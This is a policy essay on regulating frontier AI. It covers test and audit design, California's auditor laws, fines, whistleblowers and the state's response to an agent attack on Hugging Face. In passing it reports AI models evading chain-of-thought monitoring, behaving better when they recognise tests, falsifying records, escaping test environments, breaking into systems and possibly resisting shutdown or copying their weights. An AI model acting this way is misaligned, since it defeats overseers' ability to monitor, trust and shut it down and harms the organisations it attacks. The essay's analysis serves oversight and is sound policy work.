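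A developer may lose the chain of thought as a signal even if it never lets a grader see it. Astra's system card reports that its monitorability, meaning how well monitors can detect misconduct, is lower than Sol's. When instructed in tests to evade monitoring of its chain of thought, Astra could do so under some conditions. OpenAI added that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Forkast reports that monitoring Astra's actions alone worked better than it had for Sol. It also reports a warning from Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, that a larger version of a design with more hidden internal reasoning could make chain-of-thought monitoring useless.

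Regulation could add to the pressure to train against the indicators. If a regulator fined developers according to how often their models wrote about cheating, the easiest way to comply would be to train the models not to write about it. Recorded violations would fall, and both the developer and the regulator would lose a way of finding out whether the cheating had stopped.

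## Designing indicators and audits that resist gaming

Developers will respond to whatever a regulator measures, so the regulator has to make it harder to raise the indicator without improving safety. Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018) lists several ways to do this, including secrecy, randomisation, using several measures at once, and deciding some of the criteria after people have acted. He was thinking mainly of schools, employers and public agencies. AI models raise extra problems because the developer usually controls the computers on which a test runs and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

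### Hidden and rotating tests

Keeping test questions secret prevents a company from deliberately tuning a model to them and prevents most accidental contamination of its training data. If the company also learns its score only after submitting a final version, it can't test many versions and keep the one that scored best. Manheim thinks a secret measure can still motivate people who understand the goal, because they will work on whatever they expect to be measured.

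If a regulator keeps its test questions secret, a developer that fails can't check whether the test was faulty. This is a serious problem, since even a public benchmark like SWE-bench Verified had many faulty checks. The regulator could let an independent expert examine the questions on appeal, and could publish each set once it has stopped using it.

Secret measures also leak, because people work out what earns rewards and officials who want good results may drop hints. Manheim therefore recommends using a secret measure once and then changing it. AI tests can leak faster, because an evaluator who runs a test on the developer's servers sends the company every question. If a regulator draws 50 scenarios at random from a collection of 1,000 for each evaluation, a company that keeps the ones it receives will have about 40% of the collection after ten evaluations. To prevent this, the regulator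 would have to keep writing new scenarios or run the model on machines the company can't monitor.

Keeping a test hidden doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, since a model can detect that a scenario is artificial even if the scenario is new to it. Scenarios built from real conversations, like those OpenAI used to predict its models' behaviour, are more likely to help.

### Random inspection

English hospitals knew which week the government would measure waiting times, so they could bring in extra staff for that week. If inspectors choose the time at random, a company has to behave well all the time or risk being caught. At an AI developer, inspectors could use the same random samples of logs that would show how many incidents go unreported.

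Inspecting a random sample of runs is a good way to check a company's general conduct, but it is likely to miss rare, dangerous events. If agents falsify their records in 5% of runs, a random sample of 60 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If they do so in one run in 1,000, the chance falls to 6%. The method also requires a complete set of logs to sample from.

Randomness can look unfair, because two companies that behave identically may get different results. Manheim adds that random weights on different parts of a score will match the real goal less well than deliberately chosen weights. A regulator can avoid most of these problems by holding every company to the same published standard and randomising who gets inspected and when, an arrangement companies already accept from tax authorities.

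### Several measures at once

A single score draws effort away from whatever it doesn't measure. Manheim gives the example of a school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic, where science and art have a weight of zero. Even a crude measure of the neglected subjects reduces the pressure to drop them. An AI regulator could likewise measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how often its agents exceed their permissions. A developer that made its model refuse everything would improve its result on the first measure but worsen it on the second.

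Using several measures helps only if they have different weaknesses. Ten tests that a model recognises equally easily offer little more protection than one. Regulators get more protection by combining tests with other kinds of evidence, such as logs of real use, the model's internal activity and reports from victims. But the added complexity makes it harder for companies to see what the regulator wants, and Manheim warns that it also makes it harder for regulators to predict how someone will game the combination.

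### Criteria settled after the event

A company that knows the exact wording of a rule can stay just outside its scope. The regulator can make this risky by settling part of the rule afterwards. For example, it might announce five measures in advance and decide their weights at the end of the year, or drop any measure that companies have evidently gamed. This discourages companies from reading rules narrowly and from tuning to a known test.

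Setting the standard afterwards also reduces legal certainty more than the other remedies do. A company can reasonably object to a fine for failing a standard that didn't exist when it acted, and officials could use the discretion to favour friends. Manheim would leave only part of the measure open, explain the procedure beforehand and have someone without a direct interest decide. Feedback also arrives late, which is awkward when developers replace their models every few months.

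A version for frontier AI avoids most of these objections. A regulator could require developers to preserve each released model, with its logs, and could later run tests on it that were invented after its release. If an old model did much worse on the new tests than on the old ones, the regulator would learn that the old tests were misleading. It could use this result to decide what to investigate and how to write the next rule, without fining anyone for it.

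Some of Manheim's other suggestions require fewer resources. One is to imagine, before adopting a measure, how people will game it. Another is to set a pass mark instead of rewarding ever higher scores, which limits the incentive to push scores up. But a limit can become a target, as when regulators capped the hours airline crews could work and airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

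### Staking money on a statistical test

Even a hidden, varied test gives the regulator only a sample of a model's behaviour, and the developer knows much more about the model than the sample can show. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) propose making the developer bet on its own model. The developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence whose value depends on the test results. The licence can be thought of as a cap on the price the developer may charge, which rises with good results. A developer that expects to do badly would lose money by entering, so it stays out.

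Suppose a rule requires a model to behave safely in more than 90% of test scenarios. One of the formulas in the paper sets the value of the licence at

*C* × (1 + *λ*(*h*₁ − *τ*)) × … × (1 + *λ*(*hₙ* − *τ*)),

up to some maximum. *C* is the entry fee, *τ* is the required share (0.9), and each *h* is 1 if the model behaved safely in that scenario and 0 if it didn't. The company chooses *λ*, the size of its bet. If it chooses 0.5, each safe result raises the value by 5% and each unsafe one cuts it by 45%.

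| True share of safe behaviour | Average change per scenario |
|---|---|
| 80% | −5% |
| 90% | 0 |
| 95% | +2.5% |

Over 100 scenarios, a company whose model is safe 80% of the time can expect to keep less than 1% of its fee. A company with 95 safe results and 5 unsafe ones would end with about five times its fee. The regulator doesn't have to know which company has the safer model, because each has a reason to act on what it knows about its own.

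According to the paper's main theorem, such a scheme can admit every compliant company and keep out every other if and only if the prohibited behaviours form a closed, convex set, which statisticians call a credal set. The set is convex if any random mixture of prohibited behaviours is also prohibited, and closed, roughly, if a model exactly on the limit counts as failing.

A rule with two requirements can easily violate this condition. For example, a rule might require a model to refuse more than 90% of dangerous biology requests and more than 90% of dangerous hacking requests.

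| Service | Biology requests refused | Hacking requests refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 82% | Fails |
| Model B | 82% | 100% | Fails |
| A or B, chosen at random for each request | 91% | 91% | Passes |

The company has passed by mixing two models that each fail, without improving either. If each model consistently refuses the same requests, an attacker can resend a dangerous biology question until it reaches Model B. But an honest company with a single model that refuses 91% of each kind of request would produce the same percentages, so a regulator that sees only those percentages can't pass one company and fail the other.

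The regulator could then prohibit every mixture of failing models, but in this example that would require an average above 95% across the two subjects, which would exclude the honest company too. Alternatively, it could replace the separate requirements with one threshold for the average. Any mixture of failing models would then fail, but a company could offset a weak result on hacking with a strong one on biology. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues point out that checklists often have this problem, so the advice to use several measures has a drawback that Manheim did not discuss. Inspectors with access to the company's systems could avoid the dilemma by testing each model separately.

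In one of the paper's simulations, a company mixed three prohibited patterns of results. A regulator that checked only whether the results matched one of the three gave it a licence, while one that also prohibited mixtures did not. Another experiment used a program that classifies pictures of birds. A version that often relied on the background failed to recover its entry fee of 15 units, while a more careful version reached the maximum of 250. Both demonstrations are small, and neither tested anything close to a frontier model.

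The scheme assumes that companies know how their models behave and care about expected profit. It also assumes that the test sample represents real use. Volkswagen could have bet confidently on its laboratory results, and so could a developer whose model behaves better when it recognises a test. A stake gives the company a reason to predict the test result accurately, but someone still has to make sure that the test reflects real use.

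### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on how to keep testers honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, in which an auditor measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

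Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), changed this system for two years in a randomised experiment covering 473 plants. About half stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant no longer controlled the money.
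- Independent agencies made back-checks, in which they measured a random selection of plants again and compared their readings with the auditor's.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old rules, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered like the English ambulance times, but here the researchers had a second measurement, which showed that the reports were false.

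The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, the plants the regulator was most likely to punish.

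Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment and central payment remove the auditor's reason to please the plant, but an auditor on a fixed fee could still save effort by inventing readings, which the back-checks guard against. Copying only one part therefore risks losing some of the effect.

Most of the package would transfer to AI. A state could collect a fee from every frontier developer, pay auditors from the pool and assign them at random. A second team could back-check the results by repeating a sample of the tests on the same version of the model, with the same access as the first team. But random assignment needs several competent auditors to choose from for each developer, and AI has few. Trade associations told California's legislature that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent",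 according to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft of the bill.

The Gujarat auditors also had an easier job, because they knew how to measure smoke and the problem was getting them to report what they found. An honest AI auditor may not notice that a model has detected a test, and a back-check that uses the same test will repeat the mistake. The Gujarat reforms can make auditors honest, but they do little to improve testing methods.

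### Regulatory markets

Some proposals would have private bodies do more than check compliance. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The private regulators compete to develop better methods, and the government audits them and can take away their licences.

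Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works for Anthropic, propose regulatory markets as an answer to two problems. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI. The second, the democratic deficit, is that leaving the rules to industry, which has that knowledge, lets companies decide how much risk the public should bear. In a regulatory market, elected governments choose the goals and private specialists work out how to reach them.

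The government would judge each private regulator by the results of the companies it oversees, which adds a layer to outcome-feedback regulation. This could work for frequent harms such as fraud, because officials could ask why one regulator's clients had twice the rate of another's. But strict and lax regulators would both report zero catastrophes for years, and developers, like New Zealand's builders, would have a reason to choose a lax one.

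### What SB 813 and AB 1405 require

In September 2026 California adopted a much weaker version of the idea in two laws, which the governor signed on the same day. Both regulate the auditors more than the developers.

SB 813 creates a voluntary designation for the best-qualified auditors, the independent verification organization (IVO). The Government Operations Agency, a state department, must set the criteria for it. An IVO needs expertise in assessing AI risks, enough qualified staff, and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending IVOs that hide conflicts of interest or misrepresent their findings.

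According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version would have given certified developers a presumption in court that they had taken reasonable care, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows.

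AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls needed to comply with state law must be registered. Members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for ten years, and an executive order later in September brought forward some deadlines, so the criteria for IVOs are due by May 2027.

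An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor who hopes to join a developer can apply once the audit ends. In such a small field, the prospect of a job could matter more to an auditor than the audit fee.

California's laws keep most of the audit system that the Gujarat experiment replaced. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The laws ban payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Neither law provides for random back-checks. IVOs must report annually to the state on their methods, funding and governance, but SB 813 doesn't require them to report what they found at any company. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution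 after the regulator began to receive accurate readings, and California may not receive accurate information of this kind about developers.

Other states have gone further in some respects. Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The developers still hire the auditors. A bill in Congress would make IVOs compulsory nationwide.

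### Developers hiring their own referees

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, objects mainly to letting developers choose and pay the IVOs that certify them. This gives IVOs a financial reason to set low standards, and competition among them could make the problem worse. The essay treats SB 813 as a failed bill because it describes the version with a liability shield, but its objection applies equally to the law the governor signed.

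The essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that certifies a dangerous company as safe has to pay for the damage, while an IVO that does so loses at most its licence and its reputation. The premium would also be a useful indicator because the insurer stakes its own money on its judgement of the risk, as German banks did when they set interest rates. If the insurer wanted an audit before setting the premium, it could choose the auditor itself, which would remove much of the conflict of interest.

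In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman, who support IVOs, reply that insurers can't price AI risk until the law clearly defines who is liable for what, which the market can't do. Under their model, IVOs would design and run the tests themselves, and the government could revoke the licence of any IVO that lost its independence. Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813.

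The first part of this reply is partly right, because an insurer needs to know what it might have to pay for, but a legislature could pass liability rules and an insurance requirement together. The threat of losing a licence is less convincing, because the state can act only after it discovers that an IVO has been lenient, and without back-checks or a disaster it may never find out.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers can't see which AI models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. An employee of an AI insurance start-up, writing for LawAI, left open whether third-party verification would turn into "box-ticking exercises".

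Catastrophes are harder to insure against, because no insurer could cover the full damage. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected cost is $10 million a year, so the premium will reflect about 1% of the risk. Insurance would therefore give developers only a weak reason to prevent the disasters that frontier laws mainly address, though it would give them a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents.

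A regulator could combine the two approaches by having insurers cover the smaller harms and share what they learn from claims, while auditors paid from a common fund examine the catastrophic risks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic suggested a similar arrangement for evaluators, with government or pooled funding so that they don't depend financially on any one developer.

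### Fines and the chance of detection

An honest audit changes a company's behaviour only if a bad result costs it something. In the simplest model, a company compares what it gains by breaking a rule with

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If the state detects one violation in ten, the expected penalty is at most $100,000 per violation. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares the two penalties for companies of different sizes, using the 3% figure for the EU.

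| Law and company's yearly revenue | Maximum fine | Time the company takes to earn it | Expected penalty at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, $500 million | $1 million | About 18 hours | $100,000 |
| SB 53, $50 billion | $1 million | About 10 minutes | $100,000 |
| EU, $500 million | $15 million | 11 days | $1.5 million |
| EU, $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 11 days | $150 million |

Better detection can't make up for a fine that is too small. If a company saves $5 million by skipping a promised safety test, a $1 million fine leaves it $4 million ahead even when the state is certain to catch it. The deterrent is larger than the table shows, because California can claim several violations in one case and an investigation brings bad publicity and legal costs. For a company with revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, these other consequences probably make up most of the deterrent.

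Europe's percentage-based penalty rises with a company's size, but not with the danger it creates. Liability tracks that danger more closely. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's policy, argues that liability "scales automatically with the risk" and leaves the company to find the cheapest precautions. This holds only up to the value of the company and its insurance, since a bankrupt developer can't pay for a catastrophe.

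Large fines also give companies more reason to hide failures. A company that might lose $1.5 billion over a safety failure has a strong incentive not to record it, so regulators that raise fines also need to treat early reports more leniently and get better at detecting failures that companies don't report.

### Whistleblowers

Employee reports are often the cheapest way to detect more violations. More than 100 people at Cruise knew that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian, but regulators had to learn it from the video. If inspections uncover 10% of violations and employees independently report 30%, the state learns of 37%. The expected penalty under SB 53 then rises from $100,000 to $370,000 without any change to the fine.

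SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who work on serious risks and report them, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. AB 1405 protects the employees of registered auditors, who may be the only outsiders to have seen a company's unpublished results. If an auditor is lenient to keep a client, its staff are well placed to notice.

Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade people whose shares in an AI company are worth millions to report violations. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so a similar reward would be at most $300,000, and the fine would be too small to qualify under the securities regulator's threshold. Ten per cent of the largest European fine in the table would be $150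 million. Rewards that large might attract false accusations, so a regulator would have to check each report against the logs.

Employees can report only what they have noticed, so no whistleblower could have warned the state about the three break-ins that Anthropic later found in its old records.

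## Revising the rules from the evidence

Once a regulator has found a fault in a rule, how long it takes to change the rule depends mainly on where it is written. Only a legislature can amend a statute, while officials can rewrite their own guidance whenever they like. Rules that are quicker to change usually have less legal force.

### Who can change what

| Route | Who decides | What it can change | Speed |
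|---|---|---|---|
| California statute | Legislature and governor | Anything in SB 53 | An ordinary law passed in 2027 starts in January 2028; an urgent one starts when the governor signs it, but needs two thirds of both houses |
| California executive order | Governor | What state agencies do and when; it can't add to companies' duties under SB 53 | Immediate |
| EU legislation | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Anything in the AI Act | Usually years |
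| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | The compute threshold, and the criteria for designating a model by its capabilities | Months |
| EU Code of Practice | Experts and companies, convened by the AI Office | How the companies that sign it meet their duties | The first edition took about nine months |
| EU guidelines | Commission | The Commission's own reading of the Act | Weeks to months; courts may disagree |

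Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations, or add other benchmarks, as algorithms and hardware improve. It does this by delegated act, a law it makes under a power the legislature has given it. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

California has no equivalent. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis (2025). The enacted law leaves such changes to the legislature.

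The Code of Practice is easier to change than the Act. The AI Office must encourage and facilitate review of the Code "as appropriate", but the Act sets no timetable, and a company can refuse to sign a stricter version. If the Office finds the Code inadequate, the Commission can impose common rules instead.

The European Commission can use its delegated powers to help decide which models fall under the strictest rules, but the disputes of 2026 were mostly about which events a developer must report. The Act itself defines a "serious incident", so the Commission can explain the definition in guidelines but can't amend it.

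### SB 53's yearly reviews

SB 53 requires three yearly reports, each first due in January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services summarises the incident reports it receives, the Attorney General summarises whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology advises the legislature on whether to update the law's definitions.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives the text of the last two duties. The Department of Technology must consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on all three criteria, while a test of dangerous abilities would do badly because nobody knows the score before training. The department will therefore find it easier to recommend a new compute figure than a better indicator.

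The department's review also covers only three definitions, all of which concern who has to comply: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". California received no report of the Hugging Face attack because of the definition of a fourth term, "critical safety incident", which the department has no duty to review.

The timetable is also slow. The California Department of Technology considered only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, about six weeks before the attack. A comment sent in May 2026 could influence the report due in January 2027, then a bill later that year, and then a law that takes effect in January 2028. The state's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a report due every January until 2039.

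The legislature could compare the whistleblower reports with the incident reports to detect under-reporting, since employees might describe failures that their companies had not reported. But both reports are anonymised, and the Attorney General must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity, so legislators may be unable to tell whether an employee and a company have described the same event.

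### California's revision of 2026

The built-in reviews have so far played little part in California's response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI made the first detailed proposal for changing SB 53. In August the company called for a requirement to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security. In 2024 OpenAI had opposed a stricter California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

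On 18 September Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, he asked it to examine at least four:

- placing independent verification organizations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers;
- having such organizations verify companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
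- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control.

The vetoed bill had also required a kill switch, as Jefferson Public Radio notes.

The agency worked with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, whose work on regulatory markets inspired the idea of these organizations. Newsom released their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The table lists its main recommendations.

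| Recommendation | Current law | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Report a loss of control even if nobody is hurt | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | California received no report of the Hugging Face attack |
| Report most incidents within 48 hours | 15 days | None directly; the report was missing, not late |
| The state sets minimum safety standards | Developers write their own | The disputes over OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies |
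| Licensed evaluators assess large developers continuously and give the state unredacted findings | Audits are voluntary | OpenAI limited what outside investigators could study |
| Developers prove that they can shut a model down, and the state can order it in an emergency | No such duty or power | Partly, the agents' escapes from test environments |
| Whistleblower protection covers contractors and former employees | It covers employees | None known |
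| Developers report the computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state can cap it | No such duty or power | None yet; it anticipates a future danger |

### Which recommendations answer the evidence

The new incident definition most directly addresses what went wrong in July. Rob Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. Wiblin strongly supports the plan and hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. Under this definition, OpenAI would have had to report the attack and probably many of the 80 or more losses of control it later admitted to the state. What gets reported would still depend heavily on what a developer counts as losing control.

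A shorter deadline doesn't help with incidents that nobody notices, such as Anthropic's three break-ins. OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring addresses this problem better, even though the company had an interest in shaping the law.

The evidence about auditors gives good support to the recommendation for continuous outside evaluation. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, which would bring California closer to the reforms that worked in Gujarat. Wiblin says developers would also have to prove that they comply with the standards, and a court could make that proof a condition of developing a model further.

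The shutdown power goes further than the evidence from July supports. For several days OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible, but it did not refuse to stop them. During those days a state official would not have known which company to order to stop. The power is a precaution for a worse case, in which a developer can't or won't act.

The report would limit the emergency shutdown power, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would apply immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate, identify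 the lessons and update its safety guidance.

Developers would have to test their shutdown plans against a model that resists being shut down or copies its weights to another computer. The report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to shut down, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. A successful laboratory test would give little evidence of whether developers could shut down those copies.

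The proposed power furthest from the evidence concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom had not asked about this in his order. Every quarter, developers would report how they divide their computing power, including the share that AI systems use for AI research. The state could cap that share if the risk became unacceptable. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes a policy director who called this a ban, but the report proposes only a power to be held in reserve. AI Special Session, a campaign that wants a cap now, objects to the report's sentence "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

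A legislature can reasonably act on a danger before it causes an incident, but it should recognise that this part of the plan rests on forecasts. The quarterly reports would help by showing how quickly the practice is growing before anyone has to decide on a cap.

The announcements differ on who would have to meet the minimum standards. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "all AI companies", while Wiblin and UA.News describe duties for large frontier developers. A small company that adapts someone else's model would have new duties only under the first version, so the bill will have to specify which companies it covers.

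### What still needs legislation

None of these recommendations binds a company until the legislature acts. Newsom's September order could only bring forward work under laws he had already signed, such as the criteria for independent verification organizations. The state's first steps on registering auditors are now due by 1 December 2027.

On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). He leaves office in January. He said the law would come "five, six months later" if the next administration handled it (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

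He had little time left, because the two-year legislative session ended on 30 November and every bill still pending failed with it. The new legislature meets on 7 December for about two hours and then breaks until 4 January, the day the new governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, thought a special session before 4 January was unlikely (KALW, *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026).

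On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws that had not yet passed. Wolffe (2026) writes in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. Newsom did not name them, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Wiblin points out that Becerra's list does not include the cap on automated research.

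### How far the technology moves in the meantime

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Newsom published the recommendations 128 days later. About half of that time, 67 days, passed before he asked for them. This is very fast compared with meat inspection, but AI abilities also change fast.

The usual measure of that change is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, gives roughly four months. If an ability doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it has grown by a factor of

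2^(*t*/*d*).

With a doubling time *d* of 122 days, or four months, the 128 days covered a little more than one doubling. A year between reviews covers three doublings, a factor of eight. The table extends the calculation to the dates when a new law might take effect. The dates for the two faster routes rest on the assumption that the legislature finishes on 31 March 2027.

| Event | Days since the attack | Doublings | Growth in task length |
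|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations, 18 November 2026 | 128 | 1.0 | 2.1 times |
| Urgent law, 31 March 2027 | 261 | 2.1 | 4.4 times |
| Law from a special session, 30 June 2027 | 352 | 2.9 | 7.4 times |
| Ordinary law, 1 January 2028 | 537 | 4.4 | 21 times |

Wolffe writes that a law from a special session would take effect immediately, while Wiblin says it would take about three months. Wiblin's account matches the state constitution, under which such a law takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends unless it is urgent.

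Three quarters of the delay in the ordinary legislative process comes after the recommendations, so speeding up legislation would save more time than speeding up investigations. Wiblin wants the rules in force within about six months, because he thinks AI systems might be able to do nearly all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027. That forecast is uncertain, but an ordinary law would miss the date by half a year.

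These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which implies a 17-fold increase per year. The seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025 implies a 3.3-fold increase per year. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody can be sure that the trend has continued for the strongest models.

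The calculation shows that a yearly review will often assess evidence about models much weaker than those on the market. However, a model that can complete tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. The danger may hardly change for a year and then rise sharply when models can finish some particular task, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

### Whether the rules settle down

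Even when a regulator revises its rules quickly, companies respond to each new rule, so the evidence used to write it is out of date once it applies. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this effect for statistical models in *Performative Prediction*. When a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, applicants change their behaviour to suit the model, and the bank has to retrain it on the new data. They asked whether repeated retraining ever reaches a model that no longer needs changing.

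The same reasoning applies to a regulator that bases its standard on what companies do. Suppose it sets a minimum number of weeks of outside testing before each release. Companies would do 10 weeks without a rule, and they add some fraction *r* of whatever the standard requires. Each year, the regulator measures the average and makes it the new standard:

next standard = 10 + *r* × last standard.

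| Response *r* | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 19 | 27.1 | 34.4 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | Grows without limit |

If *r* is below 1, the standard approaches 10/(1 − *r*), and each revision multiplies the remaining gap by *r*. If *r* is 0.5, five revisions bring the standard within 5% of its final value of 20. That takes five years with annual revisions, or 20 months with revisions every four months. If *r* is 1.2, perhaps because companies try to stay safely above each new minimum, the standard never settles.

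Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general version. If a change of one unit in the rule shifts the data by at most ε, repeated retraining settles when

ε < *γ*/*β*.

Here *γ* measures how sharply the error grows as the rule moves away from its best value, and *β* measures how strongly the slope of the error responds to changes in the data. When a regulator minimises the squared difference between its standard and companies' practice, the ratio is 1, so the condition becomes *r* < 1.

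A standard can stop changing and still be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable rule, which fits the behaviour it produces, from an optimal rule, which gives the best result once everyone has responded. If safe development needs 50 weeks of testing, a regulator with *r* at 0.5 will settle on 20 weeks. Its data will show that companies comply on average, so it will see no reason to change the rule.

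The example also leaves out several features of frontier AI:

- **Companies plan ahead.** If there are four developers and one does four weeks less testing than it otherwise would, the average falls by one week, and the final standard falls from 20 to 18. In an industry with a thousand firms, one company couldn't noticeably lower the standard by itself.
- **The technology changes.** The amount of testing a model needs may rise between revisions, so the regulator is aiming at a moving target.
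- **Companies game the measure.** They could record more weeks of testing while testing less carefully.
- **Data are scarce.** With only a few developers, the average can shift because of one unusual release, and the regulator may respond to chance.

A regulator can keep its standard from settling at a low level by basing it on what safety requires instead of on average practice. California's report recommends that state standards refer to national and international ones. If industry bodies write those broader standards by describing what companies already do, the state will end up with much the same loop.

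### Fitting the rule to the last incident

A legislature can overfit a rule to past incidents, just as a statistical model overfits when it matches past data so closely that it predicts new data badly. OpenAI's proposal for monitoring matches the Hugging Face attack almost exactly, since it concerns a model that gets past another organisation's security and reaches confidential information. The proposal might not cover an agent that left its test environment and destroyed data without compromising the data's confidentiality.

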